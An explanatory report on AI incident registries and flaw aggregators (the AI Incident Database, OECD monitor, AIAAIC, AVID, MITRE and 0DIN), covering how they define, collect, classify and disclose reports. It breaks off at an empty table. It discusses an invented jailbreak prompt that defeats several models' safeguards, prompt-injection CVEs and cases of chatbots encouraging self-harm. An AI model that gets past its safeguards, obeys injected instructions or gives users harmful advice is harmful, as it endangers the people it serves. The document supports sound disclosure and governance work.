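# AI incident registries and flaw aggregators: what they collect, how they share it, and their limits

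## What are incident registries and flaw aggregators?

An AI incident registry collects records of events in which an AI system did harm, and usually makes them public. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, gives as examples a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market crash, and a face-recognition system that led to an innocent person's arrest. Registries are one kind of flaw aggregator, a third party that collects reports about many companies' AI systems. These reports may describe harm that has happened or defects that could lead to it.

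Companies test their systems before release, but tests cover only the failures that someone thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what tests miss: behaviour that emerges only in use, attacks, and unplanned uses. Users, researchers and journalists often see such failures first. What happens to their reports depends on where they send them, which depends partly on how they label what they saw.

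### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

The terms used in this field come from several professions and overlap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys twelve reporting systems and gives definitions that are a reasonable starting point. The broadest term is *flaw*, which means any set of conditions or behaviours of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw does not require malice or actual harm. An *incident* is a real event that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. The paper's table defines *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the word "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability", usually to mean a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

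Two examples, both invented, show how the terms divide.

*Example A (invented).* A researcher finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of four companies' models. When the researcher adds it to a request that the models should refuse, all four comply. So far, no one else has used it.

*Example B (invented).* A person asks a chatbot for advice, follows it, and comes to harm.

Example A is a flaw, and it is a transferable one because it affects several developers' systems at once. A security researcher would call it a vulnerability, and a safety engineer would call it a hazard. It is not yet an incident in the ordinary sense, but the researcher's own test could count as one under Longpre and colleagues' definition, because it made four models breach their developers' rules and that definition requires only a breach of policy. *Name it to tame it*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental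 organisation of mostly wealthy countries, would exclude the test. It defines an event as an AI incident only if the event leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

Example B is an incident, and the flaw behind it is whatever led the chatbot to give that advice. The flaw was a hazard before the person asked, and it remains one for the next user until somebody repairs it. A record of B can describe the event in detail even if nobody outside the company knows what the flaw was. B, as stated, also doesn't establish that the advice caused the harm. The AI Incident Database doesn't require such proof. Under its working definition, given in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), somebody must allege a "harm or near harm event"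 that affects people, property or the environment, and an AI system must be implicated in it.

The definitions differ mainly on whether to include "near harm". The database's definition includes it, so Uber's self-driving cars running red lights became Incident 8 even though the entry is a near miss. The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm and classifies potential harm as a "hazard". The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository includes public events that cause or could cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and a year later Sidhu and colleagues still listed the line between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. The same event can therefore count in one collection and not in another, even when editors apply the definitions correctly.

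### Where a report can go

Four kinds of body take in reports about AI systems, and they do different things with them.

| Body | Whose systems it covers | What it does with a report | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's intake channel | Its own | Checks the report and, if it accepts it, repairs the system | The reporting forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Incident registry | Anyone's | Adds the event to a record of past events | AI Incident Database, AIAAIC repository, OECD AI Incidents Monitor |
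| Vulnerability collection | Anyone's | Catalogues the weakness so that others can look it up and cite it | AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) |
| Coordinator | Anyone's | Finds the companies affected and manages repair and publication with them | CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University |

These categories overlap in practice. OpenAI, for instance, has one form for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content, and the AI Incident Database accepts hazards and vulnerabilities as well as incidents. But the difference in function is what matters to someone with a report to submit.

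The researcher in example A would have to tell four developers through four separate channels, because each developer accepts reports only about its own systems. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly share the weakness. Although example A may be invented, researchers with similar flaws asked them several times where to report, and the answer was often "several places". The CERT Coordination Center accepts vulnerabilities in anybody's systems and could contact all four companies on the researcher's behalf. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would route each report automatically, with a company such as Meta subscribing to reports that name its model.

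AVID would suit example A once publication is safe. An incident registry would not be suitable at first, because registries base their records on public documents and none exist yet. Publishing one now would give attackers the prompt before anyone had fixed the models. If someone later used the prompt to cause harm and a journalist reported it, a registry could record that as an incident.

In Example B, the person harmed, or their family, can complain to the developer, which may investigate privately. If a newspaper covers the story, anyone can submit the article to a registry. A coordinator will probably have little to do, because an instance of bad advice doesn't identify a weakness that a vendor could patch. That could change if a researcher tested the chatbot and showed that it repeatedly gives the same advice. The researcher would then have a flaw to report, which AVID could accept as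 a hazard, while a different registry would hold the record of the event.

### The founding of the AI Incident Database

Several researchers kept informal lists of AI failures before anyone built a registry. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 (*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor, 2026). He worked at first with the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profit organisations. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the first records grew out of a set of links supplied by Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, and Catherine Olsson, formerly of Google Brain. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, searched Google for key words from the links and opened whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results, leaving out cases that were hypothetical, academic or without real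 harm. The database opened to the public in November 2020. In March 2022, after a fivefold increase in funding, the Responsible AI Collaborative (2022) announced itself as the new organisation behind the database, and this non-profit still runs it.

The Partnership on AI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, named aviation's incident databases and the public list of software vulnerabilities as models for the project. Both work because of conditions that AI mostly does not meet.

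### The software model: one identifier per vulnerability

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each software vulnerability it lists one public identifier, so that companies and security teams can refer to it by the same name. Authorised organisations issue identifiers for vulnerabilities in their own areas, and the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, manages the list and handles disputes. The list held more than 141,000 entries by the time the AI Incident Database opened.

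A CVE entry is usually published at the end of a longer process. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines this process as one in which the software's vendor hears of the vulnerability first and has enough time to deal with it before the public learns of it. The finder reports the vulnerability privately to the vendor, who confirms it and prepares a fix during an embargo, an agreed period of silence. If several vendors share the vulnerability, a coordinator can bring them together. The parties then publish, and others can use the identifier to check whether they run the affected software. Security professionals have worked this way for about thirty years. Longpre and colleagues cite research that disclosure by outsiders improved security across industries and made vendors release patches faster. Governments have also adopted the practice. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure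 policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on software manufacturers.

The process assumes that a vulnerability exists in a specific version of a program. Typically, anyone with that version can try the attack and see it work, and the repaired program has a new version number. An AI model's answers vary, so a prompt may defeat the safeguards on one attempt and fail on the next. Longpre and colleagues note that models lack distinct "exploited" and "non-exploited" states. Most consumer models also run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version answered them. Suppose the researcher in example A tries the prompt again after a week and two of the four models now refuse. Those companies may have repaired the flaw or changed the models for some other reason, or the attempt may have failed by chance. Outsiders may be unable to tell which happened, and after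 an unannounced repair nobody else can reproduce the original flaw.

Part of this problem predates chatbots. Any software that runs on a vendor's servers can change without notice, and CVE has never suited such products well. MITRE does recognise some vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems, but CVE has no established way to identify a tendency, such as a chatbot's inclination to give dangerous advice, which may not come from any single line of faulty code.

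### The aviation model: investigators and confidential reports

People who invoke aviation as a model for AI often run together two arrangements that US aviation keeps separate.

One is aviation's public record of accidents and incidents. US law requires the industry to report them to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates and publishes its findings. In aviation, an incident need not hurt anyone. In the Partnership on AI's example, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns someone.

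The other arrangement is confidential reporting, as in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others about things that went wrong or nearly did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA runs the system on the FAA's behalf, so people can report their mistakes without reporting them to the regulator. It adds that US aviation reporting also comes with limited immunity from enforcement. By 2022 the system held over a million reports, according to Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More*, which credits confidentiality for the strong participation and recommends an anonymous channel for AI as well. McGregor calls the underlying principle blameless, meaning that the first time a bad thing happens is a chance to learn from it.

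The AI Incident Database borrowed aviation's idea of a shared public archive, but it lacks the institutions that fill aviation's archives. The lack of investigators is probably the most serious gap. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) contrasts the NTSB's specialist teams with AI registries that depend mainly on press coverage. It also discusses the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Regulatory bodies published detailed reports on the crash, and a later study used the public record to identify twenty-four distinct sources of risk, some technical, some organisational or cultural. A newspaper article about example B would not support that kind of analysis. An investigator would need access to the conversation, the version of the model that produced it, and the company's record of what it had changed since.

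Independence matters as much as access. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that in aviation, separating airlines, regulators and investigators keeps airlines from suppressing reports and regulators from politicising them. It also takes up a proposal to separate reporting from liability in the EU's rules on AI. At present, a company's honest account of how its chatbot hurt someone may be used against it in a lawsuit. When the AI Incident Database began, no law required AI companies to report incidents. The EU and California now require reports, but only of the most serious cases. Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, which are central to confidential reporting in aviation.

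Turri and Dzombak also wrote that AI failures tended to be specific to one system and its setting. Aircraft, by contrast, share components, so a faulty part on one plane is a warning about all the others. AI is now more like aviation in this respect, because many products are built on a handful of general-purpose models, and a prompt that works on one may work on several, as in example A. This makes the case for sharing reports stronger than it was when the registries began.

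### What the records are for

The founders' first purpose was to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes. McGregor's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), argues that companies repeat them because AI has no "collective memory" of its failings. The Partnership on AI imagined a product manager who is planning a recommendation system for children. The manager searches the database, finds Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and writes requirements to prevent a recurrence. For that use, a record has to explain at least roughly what went wrong, but Richards and colleagues agree with critics that press reports seldom contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same error.

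The OECD built its monitor partly to give governments evidence for policy, by showing which applications of AI may need a regulator's attention. Governments can manage without the engineering details of each case, but they need records they can compare, and disagreement over near misses already makes comparison difficult.

The third purpose is to hold companies to account. Sidhu and colleagues expect better public databases to put outside pressure on providers. Richards and colleagues go further, arguing that much of the AI Incident Database's value lies in what its press reports reveal about companies' conduct after a failure: who acknowledged the harm, who stayed silent, and which victims got a formal investigation and which got a blog post. Press coverage is a poor source of information about how a model works internally, but it often records what a company said when asked.

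## How do the news-based databases turn events into records?

The three main public registries are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AIAAIC Repository. All three build their records mostly from news articles and other published documents, but they select what to include in different ways. AIID's human editors apply a written guide, while the OECD uses language models. AIAAIC reviews submissions against its own guide and accepts controversies as well as incidents, so it can include events that the other two would leave out.

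### AIID: who submits and what editors check

The AI Incident Database (AIID) invites anyone to submit a source report, even if they doubt that the event qualifies. But in July 2026 the site's leaderboard credited Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents. The next highest totals were 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from Khoa Lam, a former data editor. Atherton has probably contributed more than half of all incidents, since the newest source report on the front page in September belonged to Incident 1677. The site lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, so its contents depend heavily on what a very small team has time to find and read.

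People who submit a source report fill in a form with its web address, title, authors, dates and full text. They also choose whether it documents an incident or an "issue", which is AIID's word for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. If the database already has a record of the event, they enter that record's number. Humans then review the submissions, and humans and machines classify them, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at the US standards institute NIST.

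The rules for that review are in a guide whose second version appeared on October 1, 2026. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five questions for an editor who is deciding whether to create an incident:

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a trend or a general criticism?
2. Was an AI system involved, even if nobody knows which model?
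3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Did somebody or something suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

Third, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Suppose a company collects employee data for an AI programme, and the data leaks because ordinary access controls failed. AIID would leave that out because AI played no part in the leak. But AI need not be the main cause. If a criminal uses a voice-cloning tool to defraud someone, that counts as an incident even if the tool worked as its developer intended.

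In the guide, an event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because the safeguard was part of the system. This keeps routine successes out of the database, but it also means developers can't use AIID to find out which safeguards have worked elsewhere.

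The harm does not have to be severe. A court filing with invented citations can qualify even if the lawyer later corrects it. An outage that stops thousands of people from using a chatbot does not qualify unless it leads to something worse, such as an interruption of emergency care.

Because an allegation is enough for inclusion, editors show any uncertainty in their wording. They use "allegedly" or "reportedly" in a title when the claim comes from a lawsuit or a news article, and state the matter directly once a court or regulator has made a formal finding. Editors also must not guess who the developer is. If an article doesn't identify the chatbot, they can use a general label such as "chatbot developers".

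### Incidents, source reports, variants and responses

AIID separates an event from the documents about it, and most of its other terms depend on that distinction. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. The obstruction is the incident, and AIID gives it a number. The local news story and every later article about the obstruction are source reports (the guide calls them "incident reports"). When a regulator opens an investigation, AIID adds the notice to the same record as another source report or as a *response*, meaning a concrete action someone took because of the incident. A recall, a refund or a software change would also be a response.

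If the same company's robotaxi later blocks a different ambulance for much the same reason, that is a new event. Editors may record it as a *variant* of the first if the system, causes and harms are similar enough. They can also give it its own incident number if combining the two would hide something important, such as a different city's reaction. If an engineer only demonstrates that the software could obstruct an ambulance, the demonstration is an issue. The researcher's prompt in example A would also be an issue.

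The boundaries between incidents are less clear in large campaigns. A coordinated operation that spreads fake videos can have one record for the whole campaign and another for a single video that had its own victim and consequences. The same source report may support both records.

After editors settle on an incident, they choose a baseline source. They prefer a public primary document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, then an independent article with clear sourcing, and they avoid paywalled articles if something equally good is free. They write a title and a description of about 500 characters, then fill in four fields: who developed the system, who deployed it, who suffered or nearly suffered harm, and which systems were involved. In the harm field they enter a group first, such as "elderly scam victims", and add a person's name only if it matters to the record. The date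 should be the day of the event. If that is unknown, editors use the date of the first known harm, then that of a lawsuit or complaint, and as a last resort the article's publication date.

New articles about an incident are added to its existing record, and editors revise the labels if, for example, a court case reveals which model was involved. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI played a part, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

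The rules also change. The AI Incident Database calls its criteria "adaptive", and McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the team was still refining them after eight years. The new guide applies by default to new and actively revised incidents. Editors who open an older record for another reason don't have to research which system was involved if that field is empty. Records from different years may therefore follow different rules, and a field in an old record may be blank even if the answer was known.

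### AIM: clusters of articles and language models

The OECD's process handles far more material. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024 and includes no step in which a person reviews a record.

AIM starts with Event Registry, a news-intelligence platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The platform groups articles about the same happening into "events" and tags each event with concepts. AIM takes only the events with AI-related tags, such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", which number about 1,000 a day.

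Two OpenAI models then sort the events using Event Registry's summary of each. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. The larger model, GPT-4o, labels each remaining event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (potential harm) or unrelated.

The models then read the individual articles and classify each one in the same way. In effect, the event takes the majority label. If the models labeled the event an incident based on the summary but label two of the three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If they label none of the articles as either, AIM drops the event.

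A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, which the system selects by each outlet's rank in its own country. Finally, to catch duplicates, the system finds the ten existing summaries mathematically closest to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any belongs with it. If none does, AIM creates a new record.

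The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of coverage, and warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The summary and details also date from when the event enters AIM. An AIM record therefore mostly reflects the first few days of news, whereas AIID's editors can add a court ruling to a record years later.

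The OECD gives two figures for AIM's output and doesn't reconcile them. One part of its description says the 1,000 daily events yield around 10 incidents or hazards, and another says AIM detects 30 a day on average. Even the lower figure would come to about 3,650 a year. By comparison, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 279 incidents that AIID had added in 2025 up to the time of writing. AIM's total includes hazards, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but AIM plainly collects on a much larger scale.

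AIM is also the only one of the three that does not take submissions from the public. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* noted this in January 2025, and the OECD's methodology still describes an open submission process as under development. Submissions would follow the OECD's published common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. For now, AIM cannot include an event unless a news outlet in Event Registry has covered it.

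The OECD does not verify the articles, and it is fairly open about the data's limits. Its own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. AIM is best suited to this kind of study of what the media reported.

### AIAAIC: incidents and controversies

Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC in 2019. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest one. This origin helps explain its scope, because public controversies matter to someone studying reputations whether or not there is an identifiable victim.

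According to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC is especially interested in cases that caused demonstrable harm, but also in cases where real or perceived secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. It also accepts cases involving algorithms or automation that aren't AI. If a city refused to explain how its software ranks applicants for housing and residents protested, AIAAIC could record the controversy as it stands, whereas AIID's editors would first need an identifiable person or group whom the software had ranked and some resulting harm.

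People who submit a case to AIAAIC must give their real name and email address, which AIAAIC promises to keep confidential. AIID also accepts anonymous submissions. AIAAIC submitters must also name the organisation responsible, say when the matter happened or "escalated" and where it started and spread, and link to trusted coverage. Naming the system is optional. AIAAIC says it carefully reviews every submission against its user guide. It doesn't name the reviewers on the form, and it invites volunteers on the repository's cover page.

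AIAAIC publishes its entries in a spreadsheet. According to a description by Jeremy Singer-Vine, reprinted by beSpacific, it has columns for the title, type, year, country, sector, operator and purpose, with links to longer descriptions on AIAAIC's website. The repository also has entries for particular systems and datasets.

By 2023 AIAAIC's harm classification system had become hard to manage, partly because generative AI had brought new kinds of harm. More than 25 volunteers have worked on a replacement since June of that year. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They argue that earlier taxonomies mostly served policymakers and practitioners and were often unclear to everybody else. The new taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. It starts from harms that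 people have experienced and leaves out speculative future risks.

The group met at least once a fortnight. It surveyed about 50 people, most of them users of the repository, about what they needed. It then drafted categories from existing taxonomies and human-rights charters and sent the draft to outside experts. Members tested the draft by labelling entries from the repository with a purpose-built tool and comparing their answers. Where they disagreed, they revised the definitions and tried again the following week. This is a sensible way to find vague categories, because careful people who label the same entry differently have probably read the definition differently.

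AIID's editors keep the basic record simple, and outside groups such as CSET add their own taxonomies to it. Readers can see one incident classified under several schemes, whereas AIAAIC aims for a single scheme that the general public can follow.

### Funding, size and access

AIID has the most detailed public account of its finances, which changed in 2026. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including several engineers. But traffic has outgrown the free capacity of the database's servers. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the site transferred enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database. McGregor doubts that charitable grants suit routine maintenance, and looks instead for funding from companies that sell AI governance and compliance services.

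The first group of corporate sponsors, led by Trustible, which sells AI governance software to large organisations, joined in January 2026 for a one-year trial. Trustible (2026) says it will show AIID's records in its product and alert customers when a new incident involves a model or vendor they use. It guarantees that it will not take part in or influence editorial decisions, including which incidents AIID logs and how editors evaluate them.

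McGregor's list of benefits for sponsors includes "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to its data. That input is compatible with the guarantee if it concerns software and features, but the choice of fields affects what a record can show, so development and editing aren't fully separate. Trustible's customers are companies that use AI, so some of them could one day appear in the database as deployers. There is no sign that the sponsors have influenced any record, but the guarantee is a promise between the two parties, and neither announcement describes a way for outsiders to check it.

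The other two registries have published less about their money, and the most recent figures for all three come from different dates.

| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | McGregor gave 6,173 source reports in May 2026; incident numbers had reached 1677 by September | The OECD gives daily rates (10 or 30) but no total in its methodology | Abercrombie and colleagues gave more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024 |
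| Funding | Digital Safety Research Institute, donations, and corporate sponsors since January 2026 | The OECD runs it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's catalogue, which names no funders |
| Licence | MIT licence for the software, according to the AI Incident Database | The OECD's terms of use; publishers keep the rights to their articles | AIAAIC allowed copying, adaptation and redistribution under its own terms in July 2024 |
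| Data access | Download of the complete database; McGregor also lists an API among the hosting costs | Public website; the methodology mentions no download or API | Spreadsheet that anyone can copy; in July 2024 only premium members could see the data on impacts |
| Corrections | Readers can contact the organisers or submit a further source report; the site has a page of flagged incidents | The methodology warns of errors but gives no procedure for correcting them | Contact link for comments and complaints |

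The table gives AIID's size in documents (6,173) and AIAAIC's in entries (1,500). Several AIID documents can belong to one incident, and AIAAIC's entries drew on an estimated 10,000 or more documents. The two databases probably had similar numbers of entries, although AIID's figure in the table is about four times as large.

The licence for AIID's records is less clear than the one for its software. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*, found on a test version of the site, refers to a Creative Commons licence for taxonomies that outsiders contribute, and Trustible describes its own use of the content as "authorized". Anyone who wants to republish the records should check the terms of use first. Researchers who download the data should also note the date of the download, as Atherton and McGregor advise, because the live database will have changed since then.

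### Example B in each registry

Suppose a national newspaper reports example B, the case of harmful chatbot advice, a week after the event and names the chatbot. Within two days, two other outlets mention the case in articles about the dangers of relying on chatbots. Six months later, the person sues and the company changes the chatbot's behaviour.

At AIID, somebody has to submit the first article, and an editor then works through the five questions. This case counts as an incident because the person followed the advice and was hurt. A wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a simple product error. The editor would create one incident, date it to the day of the harm, and title it something like "Chatbot Allegedly Gave User Harmful Advice, Reportedly Leading to Injury". The editor would list the company as developer and probably also as deployer, and the harmed party as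 "chatbot users", adding the person's name only if they had chosen to speak publicly. The lawsuit would be added to the same record as a new source report, and the change to the chatbot as a response.

Nobody needs to submit anything to AIM. If Event Registry picks up the three articles and tags them as AI news, the models will sort them within days. From the summary, GPT-4o would probably label the event an incident, since someone was injured. But two of the three articles are mainly about what could happen to other users. If the model classifies both as hazards, they outnumber the first article, and AIM records a hazard despite the injury. The lawsuit comes long after the four-day window, so it would probably become a second event unless the final comparison matched it with the first.

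AIAAIC would also need a submission with links to the coverage. Its record would have fields for the chatbot's operator, country, sector and purpose, and the new taxonomy would provide a category for the harm. AIAAIC could include the case even if the company convincingly denied that the chatbot's advice caused the injury, since a public controversy is enough. If the company refused to explain what had happened, AIAAIC would have another reason to record the case.

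The same case could therefore be one incident at AIID, a hazard and a separate lawsuit at AIM, and a controversy at AIAAIC. Even within AIID, records of cases like B differ in what they describe. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search AIID for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found twelve matching records for 2025. Six concerned individual people. Three were composite accounts covering many people, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The other three described safety tests in which researchers had drawn out harmful answers. Under the October 2026 guide, editors would by default leave out a test whose results had no consequence outside the testing.

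## What do vulnerability collections and reporting forms ask for?

Other collections exist largely to hold the kind of test results that AIID's editors leave out. Three of them, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative and Mozilla's 0DIN, matter to the researcher in example A, whose prompt defeats four companies' models. They differ most in who can read a report. AVID publishes its reports, MITRE passes them to a trusted group, and 0DIN gives its customers early access.

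### AVID

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, launched its AVID database more than three years ago and rebuilt it in 2026. The original covered all kinds of AI and machine-learning systems. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the new version covers only general-purpose AI: generative models, assistants such as ChatGPT, and the tools, applications and agents that people build on them. AVID keeps the older records as legacy entries.

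AVID's *Database* contains *reports*, which each describe one concrete occurrence with evidence, and *vulnerabilities*, which each describe a recurring failure. Since the rebuild, AVID has added only reports, because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Example A would therefore remain a report for now, even if others reproduced it many times.

AVID grades each report by its evidence. This suits AI models better than a simple yes or no, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If the researcher in example A tried the prompt a few times on each model, the report would be an "issue" (AIID uses this word differently). If the researcher ran it hundreds of times and gave a success rate, the report would be a "measurement". If that rate crossed a set threshold or passed a statistical test, it would be a "detection". AVID also has "advisories", which are qualitative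 assessments of several incidents, and it files CVE entries under this label.

AVID's rebuilt database opened with 277 new reports, most of which came from other collections or from automated scans. The first 58 repeat CVE entries for AI software such as PyTorch and LangChain. The next 66 describe prompts that got past models' safeguards or slipped instructions to the models. The next reports give results from garak, a program that sends a model batches of test prompts. AVID also accepts submissions from the public, and Majumdar credits companies including Wiz and Mindgard with some of the new reports. AVID plans a new release every week or two.

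In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues put the number of CVEs related to machine learning at two, which is too low. AVID's first 58 reports contradict that figure, and Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, with 2,130 in 2025 alone. Trend Micro sells security products, and its broad definition includes the tools and hardware around models. A stricter definition would give a much smaller number, but still more than two. Prompt injection alone, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, accounts for at least two of the CVEs on AVID's list, one in GPT Academic and one in the coding agent Cursor.

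### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

MITRE, which manages the CVE list, also maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In September 2024 it opened a site where organisations can report such attacks. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) says the aim is for a community of trusted contributors to exchange protected, anonymised data about real incidents. Fifteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, took part in the project behind the site.

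Anyone can submit an incident, but MITRE sends the data only to the trusted contributors. Christina Liaghati, who manages the work at MITRE, told IT Brew (2024) that MITRE removes identifying details so that organisations can report without fear for their reputations. The initiative can therefore learn of incidents that never reach the press, which AIID and AIM would miss. However, outsiders can't check or count the records.

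The site is for incidents in systems in use, so example A wouldn't fit yet. If a criminal used the prompt against a bank's chatbot, the bank could report the attack. MITRE would ask which parts of the AI system the attack affected, who used the system, what the bank knew about the attacker and how it noticed the attack. MITRE records the answers in a format based on STIX, a standard that security teams use to share data about threats.

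MITRE publishes case studies in ATLAS. One concerns Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many computers at once. Part of Ray let people submit jobs without authorisation, and its developers and others disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability or a feature. Security scans looked only for agreed vulnerabilities, so they didn't include it. Attackers used it for seven months to steal data and computing power, and Colter and colleagues give an estimate of almost $1 billion for the cost to users.

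ATLAS is active in 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly updates, more than 20 new case studies and a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident. It doesn't mention the incident-sharing site, so it is unclear how much members still use that site.

### 0DIN

Mozilla's 0DIN pays people who report flaws in generative AI. Rewards range from $500 to $15,000, with the largest for extracting a closed model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The programme is active. 0DIN last updated its terms on October 2, 2026, and its *Program Scope* lists recent models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

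Researchers need an account with their name, email address and country. They can't work for Mozilla or for the company whose product they report on, and they can't be subject to US sanctions. They may stay anonymous in the published advisory, but Mozilla requires government identification before it pays them.

0DIN accepts two kinds of flaw. A model flaw must lie in the model itself, for example in its safeguards, and must affect the latest generation. An application flaw must begin with a prompt injection and lead to an unauthorised action, such as reading or changing a user's data. Example B, where nobody attacked anything, is neither kind. Example A is a model flaw, but 0DIN makes exceptions that vary by model. For Claude models, it rejects bypasses that concern illicit substances, so if the researcher had tested the prompt with a question about making drugs, the finding might qualify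 for only some of the four models.

A researcher first sends 0DIN a short summary of the flaw. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay, and the researcher decides whether to send the details. 0DIN tries to validate these within two weeks. Once it has a contract with the researcher, it tries to contact the affected company with an overview, and the company can ask for the full report.

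The usual advice is to tell the developers first, but 0DIN pays only for flaws that nobody has reported. If the researcher in example A wants the money, they have a reason to delay telling the developers. Under its terms, 0DIN contacts the companies only after the contract is in place.

When 0DIN publishes a flaw depends on the flaw's type. A company that responds about an application flaw gets up to 120 days to repair it. If the company doesn't reply to three attempts over two weeks, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. Model flaws have no deadline, and 0DIN publishes them when it decides that they no longer matter for mainstream models. This may take a long time when a flaw affects several developers' models.

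Most of the collection is unpublished. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* counts 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, and advertises "hundreds of days" of early access for customers. Customers can use that time to protect their own products, but early access also lets more people know about an unrepaired flaw, and the terms for researchers don't explain how 0DIN vets its customers. According to 0DIN's *Product Updates*, the company released the public reports as a dataset in May 2026, which made them easier for other researchers to use.

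### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared these three collections with nine other systems. They chose all twelve from the most prominently discussed systems, and generally used one representative form when an organisation had several. The sample covers three developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), the three public registries, AVID, 0DIN and three security bodies: MITRE, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). OpenAI appears twice, with its content form and its vulnerability form on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd. Microsoft also runs an AI bug bounty but isn't in the sample. Because the sample contains only well-known systems, the results can't be read as industry averages.

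The OECD's entry isn't a public form. It is the common reporting framework, which some governments, including the Dutch, already use internally.

The first part of the comparison covers how each system works: which products and problems it accepts, how it classifies them, whether it takes anonymous reports, and what happens after someone submits a report. The second covers more than two dozen kinds of information that a form might request, from the reporter's name to the access an attacker would need. The comparison counts only what a form explicitly requests. Reporters may add more in a free-text box, but recipients can't rely on that.

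| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information | Anonymous reports | Shares or coordinates | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
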